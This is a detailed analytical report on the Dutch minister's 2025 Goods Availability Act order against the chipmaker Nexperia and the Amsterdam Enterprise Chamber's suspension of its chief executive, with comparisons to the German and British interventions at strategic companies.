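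| Export licensing | Immediate for items already on a control list | Listed goods and technology leaving the country | That the item is listed or has a restricted use | Refusal of a licence |
| Inquiry proceedings | Usually weeks, but one day in this case | The management of the whole company | Well-founded reasons to doubt its policy | Suspended directors, transferred votes |
| Negotiated agreement | No result after almost two years | Whatever both sides accept | None | Depends on the agreement |
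| Goods Availability Act | Twelve days from first report to order | Goods, which the minister interpreted broadly | The minister's judgement that an order is necessary | A veto, backed by enforcement and penalties |

Investment screening came too late for Wingtech's takeover of Nexperia. The Netherlands had no general screening law when Wingtech bought control in 2019, and the Vifo Act, which took effect in 2023, applies retroactively only to deals from September 2020 onwards. Karremans told MPs that, had the act applied, the screening office could have reviewed the takeover in advance and the government could have imposed conditions or banned it. A ban would still not have been certain. The MP Grinwis recalled that the ministry had seen no vital security interests at stake when Nexperia first went to Chinese investors in 2017.

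The government did look at one later deal, Nexperia's 2022 purchase of Nowi, a start-up in Delft that designed chips for harvesting energy from their surroundings. The purchase went ahead. Van Gerven wrote that the government eventually cleared it, while other accounts suggest that it needed no review under the Vifo Act. In either case, the issue was whether Nexperia could own Nowi, and settling it gave the ministry no control over what Nexperia did with its own factories and patents.

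Export licensing would have covered too little. Dutch controls rely mainly on an EU list of dual-use items, which are civilian goods and technology with possible military uses. Simple chips and the older machines that make them are mostly absent from such lists. Even if the machines had been listed, exporting those in Hamburg and Manchester would have required German and British licences. Patents are published, so a company can transfer their ownership abroad without exporting any secret technology. Licensing officers also cannot stop a company from closing a factory.

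Karremans would also have had trouble defending this use of export controls. Days after China's export ban began, he criticised it by telling parliament that export controls are a tool against the spread of weapons and dangerous technology, and that governments should use them as precisely as possible for that purpose. His criticism would have been unconvincing if he had just used export licences to keep an ordinary chip industry in Europe.

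A negotiated agreement could have covered the most, because the parties could agree to anything from a new board to limits on sharing technology. It would not have required proof of wrongdoing. But it would have needed Zhang's cooperation and, on some points, the Chinese government's. If the September reports were right, Zhang was using the time the ministry spent negotiating to move assets. Announcing a deadline might have made him move them faster.

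Inquiry proceedings were the most effective instrument. The Enterprise Chamber provisionally suspended Zhang on 2 October, a day after the directors petitioned it. Karremans explained the difference between his order and the court's by comparing Nexperia to a car. He had told the driver to go straight on and threatened a penalty for turning left, whereas the court replaced the driver. He acknowledged that the court's step was very effective and that he had no power to take it himself.

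### Should the minister have waited for the court?

The MP Van der Lee argued that a court case was predictable, because directors can be personally liable if they fail to act when their company is in danger. In his view, the minister could have waited for the ruling and used the Act only if he was dissatisfied with it, which would have caused a smaller conflict with China.

Karremans replied that he had no confirmation that the directors would sue and could not know what the court would decide. He said that suspensions normally take weeks and that none had ever before come a day after the petition. The directors could also withdraw their case at any time, and the court would consider only the company's interest.

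Karremans could not have started the case himself. Dutch law allows the advocate general, a senior public prosecutor, to request an inquiry on public-interest grounds, but a minister of economic affairs has no such right. Karremans also said he could not properly pressure directors into suing. When Dassen asked whether he had discussed suing with them, he declined to answer in public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how likely a court case looked on 30 September.

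Karremans's decision not to wait seems defensible on what is known. In hindsight, a two-day delay would have done little harm, but he could not have known it would be that short, and patents or production recipes are hard to recover once they have gone to China. The order may even have encouraged the directors to go to court. Karremans thought this possible but said he did not know.

Karremans's case for the Act is weaker on effectiveness. Grinwis worried that the order carried large diplomatic risks and might have little effect if Zhang ignored it. Karremans answered that Zhang usually needed other directors and employees to carry out his decisions, that the order bound them too, and that a breach could lead to prosecution. The minister could also ask foreign governments to help keep machines where they were.

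As proof that the order worked, Karremans said that nobody had taken further steps to move assets in the two days between the order and Zhang's suspension. Such a short period proves very little. The state also did not rely on the order alone. Its lawyer wrote to the Enterprise Chamber that quick action could prevent the imminent loss of crucial processes, goods and knowledge to places outside Europe, according to press reports that Kops read out. Karremans later conceded that assets could be gone before a judge could reverse a transfer, but he denied ever doubting his order.

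The more drastic options were nationalisation and state emergency law. Karremans said these soon come up in such a case, but immediately added that he had not considered using them. The MP Nanninga asked about laws against corporate espionage and theft. These would have been a poor substitute because they mainly punish people afterwards, and prosecutors would have struggled to prove theft if a chief executive had formally approved the transfers.

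The Act was thus the best instrument available to the minister himself, though not an obvious one. When the MP Flach joked that some official must have dug up the 1952 law, Karremans replied that the official was watching the debate. The Act also required the least evidence at the outset. EU law sets a higher standard if someone challenges the measure. According to Morgan Lewis, the Dutch government would then have to prove a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society.

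### What Germany and Britain did

Germany intervened at two Russian-owned energy companies in 2022, and in both cases the government gained much more control than Karremans did. On 4 April, the economy ministry made the federal energy regulator the trustee of Gazprom Germania, days after Gazprom announced that it was giving up the subsidiary. The regulator received the shareholders' voting rights and could replace managers. The ministry first relied on foreign trade law, because the sale of the company had broken notification rules. In June it switched to the Energy Security Act, a law from the 1970s oil crisis that parliament had just revised. The state took ownership of the company in November.

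On 16 September 2022 the ministry used the same revised law to place Rosneft Deutschland under the regulator's trusteeship. The company held stakes in three German refineries, and banks, suppliers and customers were becoming unwilling to deal with a Russian owner. The trusteeship was initially for six months, but the government has renewed it repeatedly. Rosneft sued, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in March 2023.

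Under a similar law, Karremans could have put a trustee in charge of Nexperia without waiting for its directors to sue. But the German law covers only energy, where it is fairly easy to say what the public would lose if a company failed. A law for all strategic technology would need a much vaguer condition, which would leave more room for abuse. A trustee chosen by the state would also have made it harder to tell China that the Netherlands was not taking over the company.

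Britain used investment screening to force the same owner to sell its Newport factory, but the sale was completed more than two and a half years after the takeover. Nexperia took full control of the factory in July 2021. The National Security and Investment Act came into force in January 2022 and let ministers review earlier deals. On 16 November 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the business. The American chipmaker Vishay completed its purchase in March 2024.

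This was a permanent solution, unlike the Dutch veto. But the British government was undoing a recent purchase of a single factory, which could not disappear while officials reviewed the case. The allegations at Nexperia in 2025 concerned money, patents and knowledge, which can leave a country much faster than a factory can be sold.

British Steel resembles Nexperia more closely, since its Chinese owner, Jingye, was also threatening to end production that the government considered strategic. Jingye planned to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which are very hard to restart once they cool. On Saturday 12 April 2025 the government recalled parliament, which passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The act let ministers order a steel company to keep using its equipment, and run its assets themselves if it disobeyed, but Jingye remained the owner of British Steel.

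The new law was stronger than the Goods Availability Act in one respect, as it let ministers order factories to continue production, including by buying raw materials. It also had the approval of both houses of parliament. Seeking that approval was workable at Scunthorpe, where Jingye had announced its plans and could not quickly move a blast furnace to China. At Nexperia, even one day of public debate would have warned Zhang while he still controlled the company's patents and money.

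## Issuing and supervising the order

Karremans's order required Nexperia to carry on as it was for up to a year and to ask him before making important changes. The fullest public account of the order is the letter the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs sent to parliament on 19 November 2025, the day he suspended it. The letter's main gap is how officials would have handled individual requests.

### What the order barred and whom it bound

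Accounts of the order describe either a freeze on changes at Nexperia or, more mildly, a veto over certain decisions. Van Gerven (2025) writes in *Dutch government seizes control over Nexperia amid national security concerns* that Nexperia and all its subsidiaries, branches and offices could not change their assets, intellectual property, business operations or personnel for a year. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists much the same restrictions. Karremans, however, wrote in the letter of 14 October for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs that he could stop decisions that might harm Nexperia's production capacity, knowledge or continuity, its future as a Dutch and European company, or its place in Europe's supply chain. Another law firm, BUREN, follows this description.

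If the minister does nothing, a company under a freeze has to wait for permission, while one under a veto can go ahead until he objects. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the December debate, Karremans said that Nexperia had to submit every decision to him and ask for permission. Article 2 of the Act likewise lets a minister ban changes made without written permission. The order was therefore most likely a freeze with exceptions on request, with the list of possible harms as the grounds for refusal.

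"Every decision" cannot have been meant literally. In a group of Nexperia's size, a complete ban on personnel changes would have required the ministry to approve a constant flow of new hires. Karremans wrote in October that the order did not prevent ordinary business, but he did not explain what counted as ordinary. Nexperia's managers had to work that out themselves and risked prosecution if they got it wrong.

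Karremans wrote in November that he had also designed the order to allow, and even require, regular production in all factories worldwide and all exports to continue. He was trying to avoid causing the kind of shortage he wanted to prevent. This worked only as long as no other government interfered. When China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants on 4 October, those plants could not obey both governments, and they obeyed China's.

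Addressing the order to the group had a practical advantage, because an order to Zhang alone would not have bound his successor. It also had a diplomatic advantage. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg)* (2025) stated that the order affected only Nexperia and no other company, sector or country. Karremans wrote that the order was not directed at individual employees, but he told MPs that it bound all employees. His two statements are compatible if employees had no separate duties under the order but could not help the company break it.

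Zhang's own company, which allegedly received Nexperia's money and patents, was outside the group. The order could forbid Nexperia from sending it anything more, but did not require that company to return anything. Wingtech was not an addressee either, and Karremans said the order did not concern its shareholding. It is unclear whether Wingtech could still have voted to replace Nexperia's directors. The minister could have argued that this was a change of personnel under the order, but a shareholder might have disagreed.

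### Moving a machine out of Hamburg

Suppose Nexperia had wanted to move a wafer-making machine from Hamburg to China in October 2025. The example is hypothetical because Karremans mentioned no actual request when he described the procedure to MPs.

The German subsidiary could not have decided this alone, because Nexperia Holding in Nijmegen controls it and the order applied to changes throughout the group. The holding's board would have had to ask the minister for written permission and explain what the machine did and why it should leave. Officials would then have considered the effect on production and knowledge in Europe. They might well have approved moving an old machine that Hamburg had already replaced. They would almost certainly have advised against moving the only machine that could make a particular product, especially if its settings contained production know-how. Moving it to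 Nexperia's plant in Malaysia would also have required permission, since the order was not limited to transfers to China.

Karremans did not tell parliament how quickly he would answer such requests. General Dutch administrative law requires a decision within a reasonable time, normally eight weeks at most. Eight weeks is a long time for a factory to wait, so the arrangement depended on managers submitting requests early and officials answering them quickly.

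If the minister had refused and Nexperia had shipped the machine anyway, prosecutors could have brought charges and the ministry's supervisors could have intervened directly. The state could also have asked a court to reverse the transfer, because breaking the order is an unlawful act. But Dutch officials have no authority in Hamburg, so Karremans would have needed the German government to stop the machine from leaving. He told MPs that such help would be very effective.

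### The supervisors and the date of their appointment

On the day of the order, Karremans appointed the staff of his ministry's Economic Security Supervision department as supervisors under the Act. According to the explanatory note in the Staatscourant, he chose them because he expected his orders under the Act to concern companies more often than private citizens, and this part of the ministry already dealt with national security in business. It screened investments and checked whether the ownership of unlisted Dutch companies complied with sanctions against Russia and Belarus. The head of the investment screening office later joined the supervisors' management team, according to Loyens & Loeff.

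These officials therefore knew a lot about who owns companies. The note does not mention any experience with chip factories, and they would have needed that experience to judge whether a machine or a production recipe was important. They would probably have had to rely on outside experts or on Nexperia's own engineers. Relying on the engineers is reasonable if they want the order to succeed, but risky if they answer to a chief executive who does not.

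The appointment took effect on 2 October 2025 but applied retroactively from 1 August, almost seven weeks before the ministry received its first reports about Zhang's conduct. The August date is weak evidence that Karremans was already planning to use the Act in the summer, because the explanatory note gives no reason for the date and does not mention Nexperia. Some backdating was necessary, since the supervisors would otherwise have had no formal authority on the first two days of the order. This does not explain why Karremans chose August, though the reason could be as ordinary as an internal reorganisation. The choice is still a good reason to ask the minister for an explanation.

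The appointment also gave a public clue to the order while it was still confidential. On 1 October, the government gazette announced supervisors for a law that no minister had used before. The notice did not name the company, and the press reported the order only ten days later.

### Two weeks from order to explanation

Nexperia's directors went to court on 1 October, the day after the order, and China imposed its export ban on 4 October. The ministry publicly confirmed the order on Sunday 12 October, and parliament received a letter of explanation on 14 October. Karremans dates the disclosure to 12 October, but van Gerven wrote that the newspaper NRC had reported the order the day before.

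Karremans could act this quickly partly because the law already existed. He also needed nobody else's signature, although he contacted other cabinet members beforehand. Because he kept the plan secret, he did not have to negotiate with anyone who might object.

Some of Nexperia's managers were also willing to act against their chief executive. Their petition came so soon after the order that they had probably started preparing it earlier, since lawyers would struggle to write one overnight. Without them, Karremans would still have issued his order on day 1, but Zhang would have remained chief executive, in charge of carrying it out.

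The speed and secrecy left little time to prepare for the reaction. Karremans said his officials had considered the possible responses and had not thought a Chinese export ban the most likely one, because governments do not normally use export controls against a single company. The MP Van der Lee thought this was a mistake, since the Netherlands had itself restricted exports by the chip machine maker ASML under American pressure. That example shows that governments use export controls in disputes over technology, but not that China was likely to cut off chips that its own customers abroad needed.

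A less likely reaction can still deserve a plan if it would stop car factories. But some of the obvious preparations would have revealed the order. If Karremans had advised carmakers to stock up on Nexperia's chips, they would have wondered why. He could have prepared a warning to send them as soon as China acted, but nothing in his public account suggests that he did. When an MP asked what he had learned, he answered that one has to take less likely events into account as well.

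Karremans also had to gather European support afterwards. By 4 December, he and his officials had discussed the case with foreign counterparts more than 130 times. By his own account, he spoke frequently with Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, for several weeks.

### Who knew about the order

The timeline that the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs sent to parliament on 2 December 2025 is the best source on who was informed. The table combines that timeline with Karremans's explanations in the debate and his written answers.

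| Who | When | Reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister, deputy prime ministers, ministers of foreign affairs and defence, state secretary for foreign trade | Before the order | Consultation within the cabinet |
| Germany and the United Kingdom | Day 0 | Nexperia has factories there, and the minister needed help with supervision |
| United States | Day 0, after the order | The affiliates rule would affect Nexperia |
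| China | Day 0, after the order | The Dutch "no surprises" policy |
| European Commission | "Soon" after the order, without a date | The effect on European industry |
| The public | Day 12 | Others had already disclosed the order |
| Parliament | Day 14 | The court had allowed publication of its case the day before |

The timeline is vague about when the Commission learned of the order. Karremans told MPs that he informed the Commission once he knew European industry would be affected, and well before the order became public. China's ban caused most of that effect, so the Commission probably heard about the order on or after day 4, which would mean that the Chinese government knew first.

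His statements about when he contacted Germany and Britain also need careful reading. In November he wrote that intensive contact with the most closely involved European partners had begun as soon as he had decided to give the order, which could mean 25 September, the day of the decision in principle. In the debate he said he had considered telling European governments in advance and had deliberately not done so. The timeline fits the second statement, so Germany and Britain were asked to help supervise an order they had had no chance to discuss.

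Secrecy before the order was obviously meant to avoid warning Zhang. Karremans said that he trusted his European partners completely, but that each additional person told made a leak more likely and that he did not have time to coordinate. The MP Nanninga suggested that he could have given other governments a general warning. This might have softened the shock, but even a vague warning from the Dutch economy minister about a Chinese-owned chipmaker would have been easy to interpret.

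After day 0 this argument no longer applied, because Nexperia had received the order and the Chinese government knew about it. Karremans then relied on commercial confidentiality. He told MPs that his ministry never discusses individual company cases, that he had always wanted to keep this one out of the news, and that he had no duty to inform parliament. He also cited the secrecy when accused of intervening as a campaign stunt before the October election. That is a fair point, since a minister looking for votes would be unlikely to hide such a dramatic decision.

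Confidentiality is a weaker reason for silence from day 4 onwards. China's ban threatened companies throughout Europe, and unless Nexperia warned them privately, they lost eight days they could have spent looking for other chips. Karremans also did not fully control whether the case stayed secret. According to his written answers (Oualhadj and Karremans), Wingtech decided to make it public. As a listed company, Wingtech had investors to inform, so Karremans should have expected this and had an explanation ready.

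### Supervision or control?

When the ministry finally issued a statement, many people read it as announcing a takeover. The headline of van Gerven's article described the government as seizing control. The statement, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025), contributed to this reading by giving "serious governance shortcomings" as the reason for the order, which made it sound as if the minister had himself acted against the management.

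Karremans's word, "supervisor", is fair in that he had much less power than an owner or chief executive. He could not, for example, choose Nexperia's products or collect its profits.

Karremans made a rule for one company and then decided himself what it allowed, whereas an ordinary supervisor checks whether a company follows rules that apply to others too. His test included Nexperia's future "as a Dutch and European company", which is broad enough to cover almost any major strategic choice. For comparison, EU merger law can treat an investor as controlling a company if the investor can veto strategic decisions, such as the budget, the business plan or senior management appointments, even if it cannot impose decisions of its own.

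The order also had a considerable effect on who ran Nexperia. Zhang had planned to dismiss fellow directors, and Karremans told MPs that this had not yet happened when he gave the order. Nexperia now needed the minister's permission to dismiss them, so the order protected the positions of people who could challenge Zhang in court, and some of them did so the next day. The minister had a temporary veto over the company's strategy and changes in its leadership, which was more than supervision but less than seizing control.

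### Would the order have worked without the court?

Several MPs doubted that the order could have stopped Zhang if the court had not suspended him. In his answers to Oualhadj, Karremans denied that he had known beforehand that he would need a court. But he accepted that the court's measures made Nexperia's board more likely to cooperate, and the order depended on that cooperation.

The state's conduct in court is consistent with that answer. In a letter of 3 December 2025, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs wrote that the measures the directors had requested would "further" reduce the risk, which implies that the order had already reduced it. The ministry would not publish its lawyer's submission to the court, but it let MPs read it confidentially because parts had already leaked. Asking for extra protection suggests that the ministry did not want to test the order on its own, though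 it does not prove that the order was useless.

The answer probably depends on what Zhang wanted to move. Foreign governments could have helped stop machines at the border, and a court might have reversed the transfer of a patent. Know-how is the hardest to protect, because nobody can make a competitor forget a production recipe. Nanninga raised this problem by asking how an order could prevent someone from sending information to China. Karremans again answered that Zhang needed other people's help.

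That reply is fairly convincing for Europe. The order gave managers in Nijmegen and Hamburg a legal reason to refuse instructions from their chief executive, and the restriction on dismissals gave them some protection if they did. Zhang was not at Nexperia's offices when Karremans intervened, which made it harder for him to act without the managers.

This argument is much less convincing for China. Karremans told MPs that the Chinese unit began to split off at the time of the export ban and that the holding lost control of its operations there. The court had already suspended Zhang by then. If a cooperative head office could not make the Chinese plants obey, the order would not have done so with Zhang still in charge. In Europe, the court suspended him on day 2, so we don't know how long the managers could have resisted him.

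## How the Amsterdam court removed the chief executive and the owner's votes

Karremans could forbid changes at Nexperia but could not choose who ran it. The Enterprise Chamber had that power because Dutch company law lets it replace a company's leadership while it investigates how the company is run. It did so within hours of the managers' petition on 1 October 2025, and Zhang and Wingtech have not regained control since. The court has not yet decided whether Zhang mismanaged Nexperia. It has found only well-founded reasons to doubt that the company was properly managed, which is much easier to establish.

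### How inquiry proceedings work

The Enterprise Chamber normally hears a case with three judges and two lay experts, such as accountants. In inquiry proceedings, it tries to find out what went wrong at a company and to restore sound management. It does not convict anyone or award damages, so Nexperia had to bring a separate lawsuit for the $2 billion it wants from Wingtech and Zhang.

Only certain parties may petition the court, including shareholders above a minimum stake, trade unions with members at the company, and the advocate general on public-interest grounds. Since 2013 the company itself may also petition, so directors can take a fellow director or even the owner to court in the company's name. Without that reform, the case against Zhang might never have started, because Yuching Holding, the only shareholder, was unlikely to petition against the man who controlled its parent company.

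The petitioner has to show well-founded reasons to doubt the company's policy or the way it is run. Strong indications are enough, because the investigation that follows is meant to establish the facts.

The court can impose immediate measures at any stage if the company's condition or the investigation requires them. If it has not yet ordered an investigation, it must first provisionally find well-founded reasons for doubt. The law does not list the permitted measures, so the judges can design them to fit the case. The measures end when the proceedings do.

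Once the investigators have reported, a party can ask the court to rule that there was mismanagement. The court can impose final remedies only after such a ruling. Karremans's letter of 19 November 2025 for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs mentions two, dismissing directors and annulling company decisions. The court can also appoint temporary directors, depart temporarily from the company's articles, place shares under an administrator for a time, or dissolve the company. It cannot make an owner sell its shares. The judges therefore have more freedom at the start of a case, when they know least, than at the end.

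| Stage | What the court needs | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | A party entitled to ask for an inquiry | 1 October 2025 |
| Immediate measures | An urgent need and, at this early stage, a provisional finding of well-founded doubts | Imposed in October 2025 and still in force |
| Investigation | Well-founded reasons for doubt | Ordered on 11 February 2026 |
| Finding of mismanagement | The investigators' report and a new request | None so far |
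| Final remedies | A finding of mismanagement | None so far |

### A ruling without a hearing

Chief legal officer Ruben Lichtenberg, finance chief Stefan Tilger and chief operating officer Achim Kempe filed the petition, according to *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech’s Control of Dutch Unit* (Peng, 2025). *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that they had considered going to court before the minister gave his order, which explains how they could file a day later.

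They asked the court to suspend Zhang, appoint an independent director and transfer Wingtech's shares to an independent administrator. The judges granted all three requests without notifying or hearing Zhang or Wingtech. In the Tweede Kamer debate of December 2025, the MP Grinwis dated the suspension to 2 October, two days after the order, but CMS dates it to 1 October, the day of the petition. In *Nexperia*, the Dutch lawyer Hennis (2025) also writes that the court took only hours, and that the Enterprise Chamber had never before granted immediate measures without a hearing.

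The court later explained that it had not waited because, in Hennis's summary, the American export restrictions and the minister's order put Nexperia's operations in immediate danger. Crucial knowledge could have been lost, and the company might not have survived. The judges therefore wanted to "freeze" the situation until they could hear both sides a few days later.

It seems odd to count the minister's order among the dangers, since he issued it to protect the company. The judges may have thought that Zhang would react to the order by moving assets faster, or that a chief executive who defied the minister would get Nexperia into serious trouble. But the order also weakened the case for skipping the hearing. It already barred Nexperia from transferring assets or dismissing managers without permission, so Zhang could not lawfully have done either while the court prepared a hearing.

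But he might have done so unlawfully, and a few days' notice would have given him the opportunity. Hennis objects that the ruling may have breached the right to a fair hearing, and that transferring shares also interferes with the right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. The law firm BUREN's *The Minister Steps In* (2025) also reports considerable criticism of the procedure, although the firm was not surprised that the court intervened.

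European human rights law gives courts some room to act before a hearing in urgent cases, provided that a proper hearing follows soon. Here it followed within a week, and the court confirmed its measures on 7 October. The lack of an earlier hearing therefore probably did Zhang and Wingtech little harm. They were without control for a few days before they could object, and the rulings that have kept it from them since then came after the court had heard them.

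The judges also imposed complete secrecy on everyone involved. Hennis writes that they wanted to let Nexperia, Zhang and the minister work quietly on a solution. Wingtech then published the outcome on its WeChat channel, and the court lifted the secrecy order for all parties. According to Loyens & Loeff, the court issued rulings on 7, 8 and 13 October. It allowed publication on 13 October.

The attempt at secrecy was unlikely to succeed because Wingtech is a listed company. Peng reported that its share price fell by 10 percent on 13 October.

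### Why suspending Zhang was not enough

The court suspended Zhang as an executive director of Nexperia B.V. and as a non-executive director of its holding company. But he remained the controlling shareholder of Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, and shareholders normally appoint and dismiss the directors of a Dutch private company. If the court had stopped there, Wingtech could have dismissed the managers who had petitioned the court and appointed people loyal to Zhang.

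The transfer of the shares prevented this. According to All About Industries, it covered 99 of the holding company's 100 shares. The administrator, a Dutch lawyer, votes those shares until the proceedings end. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal left Yuching one share so that it would keep its access to meetings and information, but the administrator can outvote Yuching 99 to one.

Yuching also kept its economic rights, so any dividends still belong to it, but the administrator has nearly all the votes on whether to pay them. If the court lifts the measure, Yuching gets its votes back without having to buy anything.

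The temporary measures could still have permanent effects. Evertiq reported that the court-appointed officials are gauging investors' interest. If Nexperia issued new shares to an investor, Wingtech would own a smaller part of the company even after the case ended.

The third measure added a non-executive director with a deciding vote, Guido Dierick, whom the court chose. Removing Zhang left his accusers in charge. Tilger became interim chief executive, while Kempe remained chief operating officer and Lichtenberg chief legal officer. All three still held these posts when Nexperia described its leadership in February 2026. They have an interest in keeping Zhang out, but Dierick's vote means they cannot settle disputed board decisions by themselves.

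The new management also looked for people through whom Zhang might still exert influence. According to Taylor Wessing, it suspended a personnel employee as a possible front man for him. The employee sued to return to work, but a judge at the Gelderland District Court found that the company's reasons for suspending him outweighed his interest in returning. The ruling does not prove that the employee was working for Zhang.

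### The allegations against Zhang

The allegation with the largest known sum concerns WSS, a struggling chipmaker in which Zhang had an interest. Hennis reports the court's provisional view that Zhang had told Nexperia to order about €200 million of products from WSS that Nexperia did not need and could not use. The judges thought Zhang was trying to cover WSS's losses with Nexperia's money. Taylor Wessing identifies the products as wafers. Some accounts give the same figure in dollars, but in either currency it is roughly a tenth of Nexperia's annual revenue.

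Lawyers and journalists disagree about who owned WSS. Taylor Wessing calls it a sister company of Nexperia, while BUREN says it was outside the Wingtech group. BUREN's account fits better with Karremans's statement that Zhang himself largely owned the foreign entity receiving Nexperia's assets.

Who would have lost money depends on whether Zhang or Wingtech owned WSS. Hennis puts Zhang's stake in Wingtech at 15 percent, so a euro that Nexperia lost cost him about 15 cents. If that euro went to a company he largely owned, he got most of it back. Hennis also writes that the Chinese government indirectly holds 30 percent of Wingtech, which means it would have borne twice as much of Nexperia's loss as Zhang did. If WSS had belonged to Wingtech, the orders would have moved money within one group. That could still have harmed Nexperia, but it would have enriched Zhang much less.

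Dutch law bars directors from discussing or deciding a matter in which they have a personal interest that conflicts with the company's. A director can break this rule even if the deal is a good one. A conflict of interest is therefore easier to prove than the charge that the wafers were useless, which depends on demand forecasts and technical details.

The other allegations concern how Zhang dealt with people who might have stopped him:

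- He took away the authority of the finance chief and others to approve bank payments, and gave it to people acting on his behalf, according to BUREN.
- He moved to dismiss a fellow director and several key managers shortly before the petition, as Hennis describes it. Karremans's November letter also mentions staff in the European research departments.
- He bypassed the works council, the elected body that Dutch employers must consult before major decisions.

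BUREN and Hennis write as if the dismissals had already happened. In its February statement, the court said only that the dismissal of European managers had been "announced". This matches Karremans's account that Zhang had not yet carried out his plan when the order arrived.

A finance chief who considers an order pointless can refuse to pay for it, but only with authority over the bank accounts. Taking that authority away would have removed one of the few practical checks on a chief executive who also controlled the owner. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a wider reorganisation, but the timing makes it less likely.

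The court's second ground in October was that Nexperia had broken promises to the Dutch state. The company had agreed to set up a supervisory board, a separate body that oversees the managers, and to give it real decision-making powers. In the court's provisional view, Zhang instead increased his own control of the company. According to Taylor Wessing, the promise was connected with the coming American restrictions. A supervisory board might have helped Nexperia argue for an exemption, but it could not have taken the company below the 50 percent threshold because it would not have changed who owned Nexperia.

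All these findings are provisional, and much of the evidence calls for caution because it came from managers whom Zhang wanted to dismiss. However, the judges could check the documents behind the orders, bank mandates and dismissals. There is probably little doubt that the wafer orders existed, but it is more open to dispute whether Nexperia needed the wafers and why Zhang wanted them.

### What Zhang and Wingtech say

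Zhang denies the allegations, according to DutchNews.nl's *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). His side presented its defence at a public hearing on 14 January 2026, which Zhang did not attend. Lawyers for Zhang and Wingtech described him as a successful businessman steering Nexperia through geopolitical trouble, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension* (2026). They also said the minister's intervention had taken Wingtech completely by surprise.

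The most substantial part of the defence was commercial. Wingtech's lawyers argued that Zhang was reorienting Nexperia towards China because China is the world's largest car market, according to Sterling and Meijer. This could explain why he wanted a wafer supplier in Shanghai. Nexperia's dependence on wafers from Hamburg and Manchester was a risk for its Chinese customers, as the company's later split showed.

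However, a sensible strategy does not require buying wafers that Nexperia cannot use, dealing with Zhang's own company without proper safeguards, or restricting the powers of managers who disagreed. A chief executive may shift a company's business towards China, but the court objected that Zhang seemed to have changed the strategy without consulting others in the company.

The commercial defence is also politically awkward, because moving Nexperia towards China is close to what Karremans said he wanted to prevent. But the defence is not an admission, since a company can sell more in China without closing factories in Europe.

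Wingtech maintains that it and its executives always acted lawfully, and that a neutral investigation would confirm this. It has also accused the Dutch authorities of interfering in the company for political reasons and told the government to "stop meddling in the judicial process". Even if these accusations about the state's motives were correct, they would not rebut the allegations about the wafers.

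### The ruling of 11 February 2026

At the January hearing the court had to decide whether to order an investigation and whether to keep its measures. Zhang and Wingtech opposed both. Nexperia's lawyer, Jeroen van der Schriek, relied partly on events since October, saying Wingtech and Yuching had shown they were willing to put other interests before Nexperia's.

The court ordered an investigation by two investigators. CMS lists four subjects: how Nexperia handled conflicts of interest, how its board made decisions, how it dealt with the Dutch government, and its disputes with its Chinese affiliates. The third includes Nexperia's strategic choices in talks about becoming less Chinese and more European (van Gerven, 2026, *Court orders probe into governance at Nexperia*).

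The disputes with the Chinese affiliates mostly began after Zhang's suspension, so they could not have been a reason for the October measures. Nexperia described this part of the ruling as a finding about "certain actions taken by Wingtech" since October 2025. In its own public statement, however, the court did not blame either side. It described a rift between the Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia, which severely disrupted production, endangered deliveries and led to many financial and legal disputes.

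This wording also allows an investigation of the interim managers, which Wingtech has requested, according to Gasgoo's *Wingtech Issues Statement on Nexperia Ruling*. Tilger, Kempe and Lichtenberg started the case as accusers, but the investigators can now examine how the three handled the break with the Chinese plants.

The judges kept all three immediate measures in place. They reasoned that Nexperia needed calm to repair its internal relations, production chain and deliveries, and therefore needed decisive managers who would not be held back by disputes with the shareholder.

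The court's task is to protect the company, whoever is to blame for its condition. Bringing Zhang back would have put him in charge of managers who had accused him of self-enrichment, which seems unlikely to have restored calm. Wingtech can fairly object that the rift developed after the court had removed Zhang. It seems unfair to keep the measures because of turmoil they may have helped cause, though China's export ban had also contributed to the rift.

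The longer the measures last, the stronger Wingtech's objection becomes. A court can reasonably ask an owner to give up control for a few months while investigators establish the facts. By December 2026 Wingtech had been without control for fourteen months, and the court had still not ruled on mismanagement.

The investigators have been working for part of that time. Nexperia's *Sustainability Report 2025* confirms that the court has appointed them. In February the court said that such investigations often take more than six months. The parties and the court will receive the investigators' report, but the public will not see it unless the court decides otherwise. A party must then make a new request before the judges can rule on mismanagement, so the case could easily continue well into 2027.

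Wingtech can appeal against the Enterprise Chamber's rulings only to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews points of law but not the facts. For example, Wingtech could argue that the judges applied the wrong test, but not that they misjudged Nexperia's need for wafers. In February it promised to "exhaust all legal means" to regain full control. No appeal has restored its votes so far. According to Global Times, Wingtech has also announced an appeal against the extra measures the court ordered in November 2026.

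### How separate were the court and the minister?

In his 14 October 2025 letter to the Dutch parliament, Karremans called the court case independent and separate from his own intervention. The MP Dassen doubted this after learning that the state's lawyer had written to the court. In a lower house debate on 4 December, he said the minister had earlier denied involvement in the case, and he asked for an explanation.

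The day before, Karremans had written in his letter for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs that Zhang's conduct had prompted both the order and the petition. But he said the state had supported the managers only to protect the public interest and took no position on what was best for the company.

This legal distinction is coherent, and Nexperia's works council had also joined the case as an interested party. But the state was an unusual interested party, because it had given Nexperia a binding order the day before and was the other party to the agreements that Zhang had allegedly broken.

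The best evidence that the court acted independently is that the managers had considered a petition before the order existed, and that the court has kept its measures in place for more than a year after Karremans suspended the order. Judges who were merely helping the minister could have given up control of Nexperia in November 2025, when he wanted to improve relations with China. The allegations about WSS would also have justified an inquiry at a company of no interest to any government.

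The court said the order played no role in its February ruling. This is believable, because Karremans had suspended the order almost three months earlier.

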